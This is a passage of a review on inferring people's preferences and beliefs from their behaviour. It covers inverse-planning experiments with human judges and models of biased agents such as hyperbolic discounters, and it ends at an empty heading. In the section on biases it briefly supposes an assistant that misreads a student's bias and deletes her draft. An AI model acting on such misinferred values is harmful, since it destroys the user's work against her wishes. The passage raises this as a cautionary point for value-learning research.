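Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method can predict a softmax learner's eventual choice probabilities with a total error that grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, both with one state and with several. They measure this error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two sets of probabilities differ. Unlike the proved bound on rewards, the conjectured bounds would cover errors from the first choice onward and not depend on how rare the rarest action is.

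Both kinds of learner eventually get things right, but people don't always. If the woman has one bad cup at the best café in town and never goes back, her regret keeps growing. An observer who assumes she is a no-regret learner will wrongly conclude that her usual café is the one she likes best.

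## Experiments on how people infer each other's preferences

Psychologists have tried to find out which shared assumptions, of the kind Mindermann and Armstrong describe, people use to judge one another's wants. They have mostly used the same kind of experiment:

1. Participants watch an agent, usually a shape moving around a simple map, or read about a choice someone made.
2. They rate how likely each goal is, how much the agent likes each option, or how surprising its next action is.
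3. The researchers average the ratings across participants.
4. They give an inverse-planning model the same information and calculate its answers.
5. They correlate those answers with the average ratings, then do the same for simpler rival models.

A correlation of 1 means the model's answers and people's ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Some rival models are inverse-planning models with one part removed, to test whether that part is needed. Others are *cue-based*, meaning they infer a goal directly from surface features of the behaviour, without simulating a plan. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of concluding that someone wants a thing because they reach for it.

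### Moving figures in mazes

In their 2009 study, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving across a grid towards one of three marked goals. They described the dots as intelligent aliens. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

A second experiment, also with 16 people, showed longer paths and asked which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien travel to its goal and then predicted its route from a new starting place. The table gives each model's correlation with the average ratings:

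| What the model assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the alien last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The first three are inverse-planning models, and the last is a cue-based rule.

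In the third experiment, some aliens made a detour through the same square from several starting places. Participants concluded that these aliens meant to visit that square, and they were more confident when the detour was longer or they had seen it more often. They did not conclude this when a wall explained the detour. The changing-goal model interprets each detour as a change of goal, so it predicts more arbitrary changes and is poor at predicting the new route.

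No single assumption about goals fits all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that participants chose the kind of goal that best explained all the animations they saw. In each experiment, the model that made the animations most probable was also the one that best matched the ratings. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

Participants also seem to have adjusted how much noise they expected. The best-fitting $\beta$ for the changing-goal model was 2.0 in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second, where the instructions said scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. The second task was also harder, which may have made participants less sure of their answers.

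### Desires for things that aren't there

The aliens could see the whole maze, so participants didn't have to infer what they believed. In the 2017 study, participants inferred beliefs as well as preferences. Its main example resembles the food-truck snapshot described earlier, but participants saw the student's whole walk. He passes a Korean truck, looks round a building at the far parking spot, sees a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck there, although no Mexican truck appears in the animation.

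The model infers desires and beliefs together, as in the earlier café calculation, but it also works out what the student can see from each position and updates his beliefs as he walks. Sixteen people rated how much he liked each truck and what he had expected to find at the far spot. Across 73 scenarios, the model's correlation with their ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When Baker and colleagues assumed instead that the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations fell to 0.72 and −0.02. When they assumed that walking took him no effort, the correlations fell to 0.75 and 0.10. Each change lowered both correlations, which is good evidence that people infer desires and beliefs together.

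The high figure for desires mostly reflects differences between seven broad kinds of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Within each kind, the model's finer predictions about desires gave no detectable improvement, although its finer predictions about beliefs did help. The researchers also left out five scenarios in which no rational plan explained the student's path, so the results provide little evidence about how people interpret behaviour that makes no sense to them.

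In a second experiment, participants knew an agent's preferences and had to infer where the food carts were. The agent preferred cart A to B and B to C, and A and B might be closed. In one animation, the agent sees the cart to the north, walks on until it can see the one to the west, and returns to the north. It would have kept looking if a better cart might still be open elsewhere, so the western cart must be A, and closed, and the northern one must be B. Participants overwhelmingly gave this answer. The model's correlation with their ratings across 19 paths was 0.91, although the researchers had not developed it for this kind of inference.

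### What a single choice reveals

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, studied how people infer preferences from choices in a task without movement or beliefs. They gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing the options someone had faced and the one they had picked. The options were bags of candy for 43 students and sets of electric shocks for the other 42. The chosen option always included item X, and the students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for candy X or a tolerance for shock X.

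The model adds up the values of the items in each option, applies softmax choice and uses Bayes' rule to infer the value of X. In a simplified example, each candy is worth 1 with probability 0.6 or 2 with probability 0.4, so its expected value is 1.40 before any choice:

| Choice | Expected value of X afterwards | Probability of the choice if no candy is worth more than X |
|---|---|---|
| X and A, over X and B | 1.40 | 0.50 |
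| X and A, over B | 1.45 | 0.82 |
| X, over A | 1.51 | 0.59 |
| X, over A or B | 1.56 | 0.42 |

The first choice is no evidence of a preference for X, because both bags contain it. The second is only weak evidence, since most people would take two candies over one. An observer who looked only at the last column would think the second choice was the best evidence, because that column doesn't show how likely someone who didn't care about X would be to make the same choice.

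The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking for candy and 0.90 for shocks, without any parameters fitted to their answers. A ranking based only on the probability of the choice given a strong preference for X had correlations of −0.51 and −0.28, and a ranking based on how surprising the choices were overall had correlations of 0.74 and 0.59. People seem to combine the two considerations, as Bayes' rule requires.

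A second experiment tested a case that an earlier theory couldn't resolve. In this case, Lee picks a bag with candies X and A over two other bags of two candies, while Rachel picks X alone over two other single candies. Rachel's choice is less ambiguous because she took only X, but Lee gave up more candies to get it. Under the model, Rachel's choice is slightly stronger evidence of a preference for X, and participants agreed.

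In a third experiment, 30 people judged that someone who made the same choice several times probably liked X more than someone who made it once. If people always took their favourite option, the repeats would add no information. Participants must therefore have expected choices to be somewhat noisy, as they are in a softmax model.

### Carrying a preference to new surroundings

If people infer a preference rather than a habit, they should be able to use it on an unfamiliar map. Wise, Charpentier and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, using a game with 510 players. Players steered a robot to collect coins while avoiding a monster that was attracted to either trees, red ground or the robot itself. Each game used a new map, but the monster's preference stayed the same.

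In the first experiment, 150 players predicted the monster's next move before seeing it, and their predictions improved from game to game. After each game, they also rated how much the monster liked each feature. Almost all players (99.3%) did better than someone who had learned nothing about the monster's preference.

A model that planned from the monster's true preference matched the players' predictions better than models that learned which way it tended to move. A mixture of the two approaches did best, with an average weight of 0.87 on planning. Because Wise and colleagues gave the planner the true preference, this comparison shows how people use a preference but not how they infer it.

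When the inference was studied separately, the most successful model generated possible preferences and used the map to test them against the monster's moves. It did better than methods that only counted the features the monster met or was heading for, but its adjusted $R^2$ was only 0.09, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Maximum-entropy IRL also did worse than this model, partly because the version tested assumes that features stay in place, and the robot moves.

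In a second experiment, 80 players knew that the monster liked trees. They usually went for the richer patch of coins if the monster's route to the trees would keep it out of their way, and for a poorer patch if it wouldn't. A planning model that simulated the monster pursuing its goal explained these choices better than models in which the monster moved at random or was left out.

### Adding physics to the observer's model

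An agent on a grid is described only by the square it occupies, but people also have to judge what someone can see past a barrier, or whether they are strong enough to move an object. To model these judgments, two studies from 2026 include a physics simulator in the model of the observer.

Chen, Chung and colleagues (2026, *POPKI*) studied how people take into account what an agent has seen when inferring its preferences. In their three-dimensional animations, a block with eyes repeatedly approaches one of two objects. Sometimes it can see both, sometimes a barrier hides the other object throughout, and sometimes it sees both before a barrier drops in front of one. In the final scene, both objects are visible, and the block goes to either the object it approached before or the other one.

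Their model, also called POPKI, works as follows:

1. The physics engine calculates which objects the agent can see at each moment.
2. The model adds these to a record of what the agent knows.
3. A motion planner generates paths to the objects the agent knows about, for each possible set of preferences.
4. The model compares these paths with the agent's real path and updates the probability of each set.
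5. In the final scene, the less likely the agent's path is given the inferred preferences, the higher the model's surprise.

Eighty-four people rated how surprising each final scene was. A switch to the other object surprised them a lot if the agent had previously seen both, but much less if it had seen only one. Repeatedly approaching the only object you know about is weak evidence that you prefer it. The model's correlation with their ratings was 0.85, compared with 0.38 for a trained neural network given the same visibility information.

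People were about 20% less surprised when a barrier had dropped partway through than when the agent had seen both objects throughout, perhaps because they thought the agent might have forgotten one of the objects. Chen and colleagues describe this difference as statistically insignificant, and their model, which doesn't include forgetting, doesn't reproduce it. The trained networks they compared with the model lack both a physics engine and a planner, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the physics engine contributes.

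*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) included an inverse planner without physics. Its animations show two shapes that may help, hinder or ignore each other while moving objects around. The shapes differ in size and strength, and there are 36 possible goals. Two hundred people judged the shapes' goals and relationship in 100 videos, with 20 people per video.

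The model, SIMPLE, guesses the shapes' goals, relationship and strengths, then simulates the resulting movements, including any collisions. It finds a stretch of the video where the simulation doesn't match the shapes' movements, uses that stretch to propose a better guess, and repeats. Its correlation with people's judgements was 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships, while every rival model scored below 0.6. The correlation between random halves of the participants was 0.92 for goals and 0.96 for relationships, so the model still doesn't capture everything that people's judgements have in common.

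The planner without physics often detected when two shapes were acting independently, but it identified only 35% of their goals in those videos. People may need a physical simulation to work out what someone is trying to do with a heavy object, but not to see that two people are acting independently.

### The case for reading surface cues

People probably don't run thousands of simulations whenever they see someone cross a room. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their model is too slow to describe quick everyday judgements, and that people may often use simple heuristics without physical simulation. Simple cues can also predict people's judgements very well. In the first maze experiment, the last-move rule had a correlation of 0.96 with people's ratings, compared with 0.97 for the best planning model.

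The other studies with cue-based rivals give a mixed picture:

| Judgement | Inverse-planning model | Cue-based rival |
|---|---|---|
| Which truck the student likes | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| What he expected at the far spot | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Where the hidden carts are | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Strength of preference for candy X | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Tolerance for shock X | 0.90 | 0.88 |

For the trucks and carts, the rival model used the agent's movements towards or away from each place. For the candy and shocks, it used up to ten features, such as how many items the person took and how many they gave up. The figures in the last two rows are for choices the researchers had not used to fit the rival model.

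The shock rankings provide the best evidence that people use cues. For 21 of the 39 people in the final analysis, a single feature predicted their ranking better than the inverse model did. However, Jern and colleagues picked the best feature for each person afterwards, and they ended up with five different features. People in the shock condition also agreed with one another less than those in the candy condition. Some of them probably used a shortcut, though not all the same one.

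The two accounts' predictions differ most clearly when the agent's latest move is uninformative but its earlier path is informative. In some of the maze animations, the alien went around a wall that had a gap in it, then moved in a direction that suited goals A and B equally. An alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the last-move rule predicted about equal ratings. Someone could add a cue for when the agent ignores a shortcut, but recognising a shortcut to B requires working out the best route to B, which is a form of planning.

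Another test used two shapes pulling an object in opposite directions, which move together much as two helpers would. A network trained to recognise relationships from the shapes' movements classified none of these contests correctly and often mistook them for cooperation. SIMPLE got 91% of the relationships right, because two agents trying to take the object to the same place would not move so jerkily.

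Cues also transfer poorly between tasks. The cue-based model in the food-truck study needed 10 fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second. The last-move rule's correlation fell to 0.54 in the maze task that required predictions from a new starting place.

These results favour planning as a description of what people's judgements depend on, but they don't show that people go through the model's steps. Ying and colleagues suggest that a fast network could learn to reproduce a slow inverse planner's answers. If people do something similar, they could recognise familiar situations from cues and still draw the conclusions that planning would support.

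### How accurate the judgements are

A high correlation with human ratings shows that a model infers preferences as people do, but not that the inferences are correct. If the model and the raters both wrongly assume that the woman knows the corner café has reopened, they will make the same mistake about her tastes.

In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge contestants in a game show where two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, they get nothing. From a single choice, observers inferred how much a player cared about money, fairness and reputation. The researchers tested whether their model agreed with the observers, not whether either was correct, and they note that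 people make systematic errors in predicting others' emotions in some contexts.

Some of the studies could check participants' answers against the correct ones. Participants in the main study by Ying and colleagues identified 78% of the shapes' goals and 89% of their relationships. In a separate test, three people steered the shapes towards assigned goals, and the most common answer among viewers was correct for 96.5% of the goals. These results are encouraging, but the viewers chose from a list, and the people steering were not pursuing goals of their own. The monster in Wise and colleagues' prediction experiment was even easier to read, because it always took the best move towards the one thing it liked. The preferences of someone who gives in to temptation are likely to be harder to infer.

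People's own tastes can also distort their judgements. Jern and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which people's opinions of political candidates influenced what they thought other voters felt about those candidates, even when the others had voted differently. In Bayesian terms, the participants were using their own preferences as a prior, which helps when other people have similar preferences but misleads otherwise.

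Average ratings also hide how much observers differ. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* says the food-truck model succeeds at least in constrained settings with few possible desires and beliefs. It argues that predicting a particular observer's judgement also requires knowing what kind of mind that observer thinks the agent has. Differences in this assumption may explain why some people judge others more accurately.

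## Tests on agents with false beliefs and biases

Softmax choice treats an agent's mistakes as random. Suppose a woman passes a bakery on her way home, buys a cake on 80% of evenings and regrets it every time. An observer who assumes softmax choice with $\beta = 1$ will infer that the cake is worth about 1.4 more to her than going home without it. Watching her for another year only makes the observer more confident, because she keeps repeating the same mistake and it doesn't average out as random errors would. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

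An observer can account for an agent's mistake by including it in the planner, but including the wrong mistake can be as bad as ignoring it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An observer who wrongly assumes that the student has a weakness for short-term rewards may conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

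### Naive and Sophisticated agents

Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. An agent with a constant discount factor can't have both preferences, because a day's delay always reduces a reward by the same proportion. *Hyperbolic discounting* allows both by multiplying a reward $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$, where $k$ sets the strength of the discounting. With $k = 1$ and steps of one day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, while $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23. The agent therefore plans to wait for the $110, but on day 30 it prefers the $100.

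Suppose a donut is worth 10 when eaten and −8 one step later, while a vegetarian meal is worth 2 when eaten and 8 one step later. Overall, the donut is worth 2 and the meal 10. If $k = 1$ and walking costs nothing, the agent values them like this:

| Situation | Donut | Vegetarian meal |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 3 steps from the donut shop and 5 from the café | 0.90 | 1.48 |
| At the donut shop, 2 steps from the café | 6.00 | 2.67 |
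| At the start, with a 7-step route to the café that avoids the donut shop | 0.90 | 1.14 |

A *Naive* agent and a *Sophisticated* agent both think the café is better than the donut shop. The Naive agent assumes that its later self will weigh the options as it does now. It takes the short route, expecting to walk past the donut shop, but goes in when it gets there. The Sophisticated agent foresees that the short route would end in a donut. Judged from the start, that outcome is worth 0.90 and the long route is worth 1.14, so it takes the long route and eats at the café.

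In the notation used so far, the agents of Evans and colleagues choose action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\,Q_d(s,a))$, where

$$Q_d(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1+kd} + E_{s',a'}\big[Q_{d+1}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $d$ is the delay between the present and the moment being simulated. The next state $s'$ comes from the world model, and the next action $a'$ comes from the agent's prediction of its own behaviour. The program for this consists of two functions that call each other:

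1. The choice function asks for the expected utility of every action and applies the softmax rule.
2. The utility function discounts the immediate reward and simulates the next state.
3. It then runs the choice function in that state to predict the agent's next action, and adds the utility of what follows.
4. The calls continue until the simulated episode ends.

The Naive and Sophisticated agents differ only in the delay they pass on in step 3. The Naive agent passes on $d+1$, so its simulated later self still discounts rewards by their delay from today. The Sophisticated agent passes on 0, so its simulated later self doesn't discount an immediate reward at all. Since $d$ is 0 whenever either agent really acts, only the Sophisticated agent predicts its own choices correctly.

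### Two donuts and one vegetarian meal

The observer infers the agent's type (Naive, Sophisticated or non-discounting), its utilities, its beliefs about which places are open, the discount strength $k$ and the amount of noise. Evans and colleagues give each quantity a uniform prior over a limited range, divide the ranges into a grid and enumerate every combination.

If the agent heads for the café and ends up in the donut shop, the observer concludes that the agent is either very noisy or Naive. A Naive agent must prefer the café to the donut shop, since it set out for the café, but not strongly enough to resist the donut. If the agent instead takes the long way round to the café, it may be avoiding temptation. If that route also passes a noodle shop that has closed, the agent may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure, so the posterior assigns probability to both explanations.

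In one case, the observer sees three episodes on slightly different maps. The agent eats at the donut shop in two of them and takes a long detour to the café in the third. The model still gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. The detour is hard to explain if the agent likes donuts best, but a Sophisticated agent that prefers the café may still go straight to a donut shop when every route to the café passes one. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the detour as noise.

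A probability of 0.59 means odds of only about 1.4 to 1 in favour of the café. This probability depends on the priors, and it rises if the observer initially considers high noise less likely.

### What human judges made of the same behaviour

Evans and colleagues then showed the episodes to people, reasoning that people are good at reading preferences in simple, familiar situations. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the agent knew everything about the restaurants and saw two earlier episodes that suggested it preferred the café. They then rated four explanations of its latest walk. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for the Naive path and avoiding temptation for the Sophisticated path.

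In the second experiment, the judges saw no earlier episodes, and the agent might have false beliefs. The judges wrote their own explanations, 31 people for the Naive path and 40 for the Sophisticated one. This time they mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains these paths only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, while a false belief about what is open explains them under many different utilities.

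The third experiment used the three episodes with two donuts. Of 50 judges, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, which is close to the model's 0.59 but not significantly different from an even split. The result is evidence against the simplest rule, that people like best what they choose most often, since about half the judges reached a different conclusion from the one the rule implies.

As in the earlier experiments with human judges, agreement doesn't show that the inferences are correct. Evans and colleagues list finding a different standard as a priority for later work.

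### Learning mistaken beliefs from known goals

The agents above could be wrong about which shops were open. People can also be wrong about what their actions do, for example when a driver brakes too late on ice. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer such beliefs in two stages. The observer first watches the user do tasks whose rewards it knows, and infers which world model $p_A$ would make those actions sensible. It then holds $p_A$ fixed and infers what the user wants in new tasks. Similarly, someone who knows that the woman is going to the post office and sees her walk the long way round can infer that she hasn't heard about the new passage, and can use this to interpret her next trip for coffee.

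Their algorithm, *inverse soft Q-learning*, gives each training task $i$ its own table or network of action values, $Q_i$, but uses the same $p_A$ for all of them. If the values are consistent with the user's beliefs, the following error is zero for every state and action:

$$\delta_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) - \sum_{s'} p_A(s'|s,a)\,\big[r_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big]$$

The algorithm adjusts the values and $p_A$ together to minimise

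$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,\text{data}} \log \pi_i(a|s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\sum_{s,a}\delta_i(s,a)^2$$

The first part of the formula rewards predicting the user's actions, the second penalises inconsistency, and $\rho$ sets the balance between them. The formula does not use the actions' real outcomes, because those reflect the real world rather than the user's beliefs.

Reddy and colleagues use several training tasks because one isn't enough. If the user always steers towards the same target, the algorithm can fit all of the user's behaviour with a model in which the user believes every action leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues also test a prior that assumes the user confuses one action with another, so the user expects the result of some real action, though perhaps not the one they chose.

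The researchers simulated users with severely distorted beliefs, so they could compare the algorithm's estimates with the beliefs they had assigned. The algorithm recovered those beliefs accurately in a grid world and in a continuous two-dimensional task. Accuracy improved with more training tasks, and the action-confusion prior helped when the user's beliefs were close to reality. In the grid world, the researchers also tested the second stage, which learns rewards. Standard IRL, which assumed that users understood the real dynamics, failed to learn their rewards, but the same method succeeded when it used the recovered beliefs. A third method, which estimated rewards and beliefs simultaneously without known goals, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage approach.

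Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player uses three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as nine tasks with known rewards. Players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The algorithm found that their actions made more sense in a slower version of the game. An assistant then used this slower version to work out where the player expected each command to take the craft, and replaced the command with one that would take it there in the actual game.

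With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. They also made 84 actions per minute instead of 18. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

The improvement is evidence that the recovered beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. A player who fires the thrusters too late because of slow reactions would look much like one who thinks the game is slower than it is. The study also compared the assistant only with unassisted play. The assistant slowed the craft by 30%, which might have made landing easier whatever the players believed. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare the recovered beliefs with a real user's true ones. They tested reward inference only on simulated users.

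### Planning with part of the task left out

People who know how the world works may still plan with a simplified version of it, as the maze experiments on construals found. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) infer the simplification and the reward together. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard she can reach only through an unlocked building. If it doesn't occur to her that she can walk through buildings, she will go to the restaurant, and an observer who doesn't account for this gap in her planning will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

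Rane and colleagues used mazes where blocks have light-blue notches that a person can walk through. A simulated walker either uses the notches or treats each block as solid, and prefers either a pink goal or a yellow one. One walker preferred pink but treated the blocks as solid, so it could reach pink in only one of three mazes and went to yellow in the others. An observer that inferred only the reward concluded with high confidence that this walker preferred yellow. An observer that also inferred whether the walker used the notches concluded, correctly, that it preferred pink.

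A hundred people judged the same walkers. For the difficult one, 70% gave the right answer, as did at least 98% for each of the other three. Their judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint model and 0.757 with the reward-only model, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The instructions told participants that some walkers might not pay attention to the notches, and that everyone would choose their preferred colour if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can use inattention to explain a walker's choice when they are told it is possible, but it does not show whether they would have thought of it themselves.

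Rane and colleagues also give a bound on how much a learner can lose by ignoring the simplification. The loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\big|p(s'|s,a) - p_c(s'|s,a)\big|$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward and $p_c$ is the simplified model. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, no policy can earn more than 10 in total. Yet moving just five percentage points of probability from one outcome to another already allows a loss of up to 9.

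*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* assumes the reward is known and infers what a driver tends to overlook. Before each trip, a simulated driver picks a construal by trading off results against effort, as in the maze experiments, but a bias can make it more or less likely to notice ice, traffic cones or parked cars. The researchers generated 1,000 drivers and estimated the three biases of each from 125 trips. The estimates were accurate for ice and cones but less so for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers usually think about parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias seldom affects their driving.

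They also fitted standard IRL to a driver who tended to ignore ice. They gave the method the true reward and let it adjust the noise, the discounting and an added bonus for driving on ice. The best fit was too noisy and mostly kept to one of two ice patches that the real driver had used about equally. A theorem by Cao and colleagues implies, however, that a reward that can differ for every state and action could reproduce how often the driver took each action in each place. But that reward would describe a driver who likes particular patches of ice, and it would be useless on another road.

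A larger test used ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The researchers simulated 215 drivers in these scenes, each attending to one other vehicle at a time, and recovered each driver's biases from about 12 minutes of driving. Only the other vehicles followed paths recorded from human traffic.

### Learning the bias from data

All these observers start from a specific list of possible mistakes. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself from data. Because an unrestricted planner can explain any behaviour with any reward, they assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks. They then added one of two further assumptions:

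- The observer knows the reward in some of the tasks. It trains a neural network to plan as the agent does in those tasks, then searches for the rewards that would make this network reproduce the agent's behaviour in the others.
- The agent is close to optimal. The observer trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the agent.

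They tested both versions on simulated agents in random 14-by-14 mazes. The agents included Naive and Sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners, and planners who were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each also had a version with softmax noise. To score an inferred reward, the researchers planned optimally with it and measured how much of the best possible true reward the plan earned:

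| Agent | Network that assumes optimal choice | Network that assumes softmax choice | Learned planner, some rewards known | Learned planner, no rewards known | Exact planner, near-optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Naive | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 71% | 82% | 87% | 98% |
| Softmax | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Naive with softmax noise | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
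| Average of all 12 agents | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

Learning the planner gave the best average results. But for agents without noise, an exact planner usually did better than any of the networks, even when it ignored the agent's bias. Shah and colleagues conclude that the networks' inaccuracy outweighed what they gained from learning the bias, and recommend a middle ground between learning everything and assuming one bias.

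The scoring is also lenient because, as they point out, finding the single best square and staying there earns nearly the full reward. An observer can usually find that square by seeing where a biased agent ends up, so the high scores in the last column don't show that biases are harmless in general.

In their most telling result, an observer learned the planner and the rewards together without starting from an optimal planner. Acting on the rewards it inferred earned about 3% of the maximum, because nothing prevented the observer from confusing what an agent wanted with what the agent avoided. Yet this observer was the best at predicting what agents would do in new mazes with the same rewards. It predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 64% when it started from an optimal planner. The exact planner, whose inferred rewards earned 98%, predicted only 26%, partly because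 several actions are often equally good. A researcher who could observe only the agents' behaviour, and ranked the methods by how well they predicted it, would have picked one whose inferred rewards were almost useless.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) offers one version of the middle ground. It defines a broad family of planners with interpretable parameters, such as how flexible an agent's decisions are, how much surprise it tolerates and how optimistic its beliefs are. The agent may have a wrong model of the world and may also revise its beliefs incorrectly when it sees something new. The observer learns these parameters from behaviour, so the researchers have to specify only the kinds of mistake, not their size.

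### When a bias makes preferences easier to infer

Inferring a biased agent's preferences is not always harder than inferring a rational agent's. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) creates biases by changing one part of the planning recursion at a time. It models optimism by raising the probability of good outcomes, and an illusion of control by making likely outcomes more likely still. Other changes make the agent overweight losses, care only about the best moment of an experience, or plan too few steps ahead.

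They measured the observer's *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward, so lower is better. In small random environments, when the observer knew the agent's bias, every bias except distorted weighting of gains and losses had at least one setting that led to better inference than perfect rationality.

In one driving example, a simulated driver wants to merge into traffic, and an observer tries to infer which of four possible ways it weighs speed against other things. When the driver plans seven steps ahead, it merges between two cars whatever its preferences. When it plans three steps ahead, it merges if it cares little about speed and swerves off the road to overtake if it cares a lot. The observer's log loss was 1.38 for the far-sighted driver, the same as giving each possibility a 25% chance. For the short-sighted driver it was 0.69, equivalent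 to giving the correct possibility a chance of about 50%.

Chan and colleagues also prove that in some tasks a rational agent's behaviour reveals nothing about its reward, while a softmax agent's policy reveals its reward completely, because the agent's choice frequencies reflect the strength of its preferences.

The advantage disappears if the observer assumes the wrong bias. When the observer treated biased agents as softmax choosers, its log loss was often higher than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. With 64 equally likely rewards, an observer that learns nothing has a log loss of 4.2. One that becomes confident in the wrong reward and gives the true one a probability of 0.1% has a log loss of 6.9. In one grid world, a short-sighted agent takes a small reward because the larger one is beyond its planning depth. An observer that assumes softmax choice infers that the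 two rewards are about equally good.

An approximately correct model of an agent's bias was often enough to improve inference. Observers that knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than those that assumed softmax choice. Observers that knew an agent was short-sighted but confused a limited number of planning steps with heavy discounting usually did better too. Those two kinds of short-sightedness are closely related, however, so the result is little evidence of how an observer would do if it mistook false beliefs for temptation.

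### Tasks that hide the agent's limits

Even an observer that considers the right set of possible mistakes cannot tell which ones an agent makes if they all lead to the same behaviour in the task. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a task called Mouselab. The agent faces a branching tree with hidden rewards, pays 1 for each reward it chooses to reveal, and then picks a path. The simulated agents planned one, two or three steps ahead and could remember either the last two or the last five rewards they had revealed.

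In a tree two levels deep, all these agents behaved so similarly that the observer's posterior stayed at the prior. In a tree five levels deep, the observer identified the right combination of planning depth and memory 88% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Shallower trees of three or four levels gave more information per click, which would matter with human participants who get tired.

In the two-level tree, the observer probably broke ties by giving the same answer every time. The posterior didn't change, and the overall success rate was exactly one in six, as expected if that answer was right for one of the six kinds of agent. This would explain why the observer appeared to identify agents with the shortest planning depth and smallest memory perfectly. Dubey and colleagues suggest instead that simple strategies are easy to recognise in small trees.

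### What the tests tell the observer in advance

Chan and colleagues simulate people because researchers can't assign a real person a single bias. People have many biases at once, and psychologists haven't discovered them all. Researchers also can't simply collect pairs of behaviour and true reward from volunteers, because they would have to infer the rewards from what the volunteers do or say, and the same unknown biases could distort that inference.

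Simulation solves this problem, but the researchers who write the agent usually write the observer as well:

| Test | What the observer infers | What the observer already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Utilities, beliefs, discounting, noise | The three possible types of agent |
| Reddy and colleagues | Mistaken dynamics, then rewards | The rewards in the training tasks, and that errors come from mistaken dynamics |
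| Rane and colleagues | The preferred goal and use of notches | That notches are what people overlook |
| *Estimating cognitive biases* | The strength of three attentional biases | The reward and the list of biases |
| Shah and colleagues | The planner and the rewards | That the planner stays the same, plus some rewards or near-optimality |
| Chan and colleagues | The reward | In the main tests, the type and strength of the bias |
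| Dubey and colleagues | Planning depth and memory | The rewards and how the planner works |

Such tests can show that an algorithm works when its assumptions hold, and how badly it does when the researchers violate one of them. Failures are especially informative, because a method that can't recover the parked-car bias from a simulated driver is unlikely to recover it from a human one. But success doesn't show that human mistakes belong to the family in the last column. Shah and colleagues assume the least about the kind of mistake, and their networks lost about a tenth of the achievable reward even when the agent made no mistakes.

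### Asking about what the demonstrator neglected

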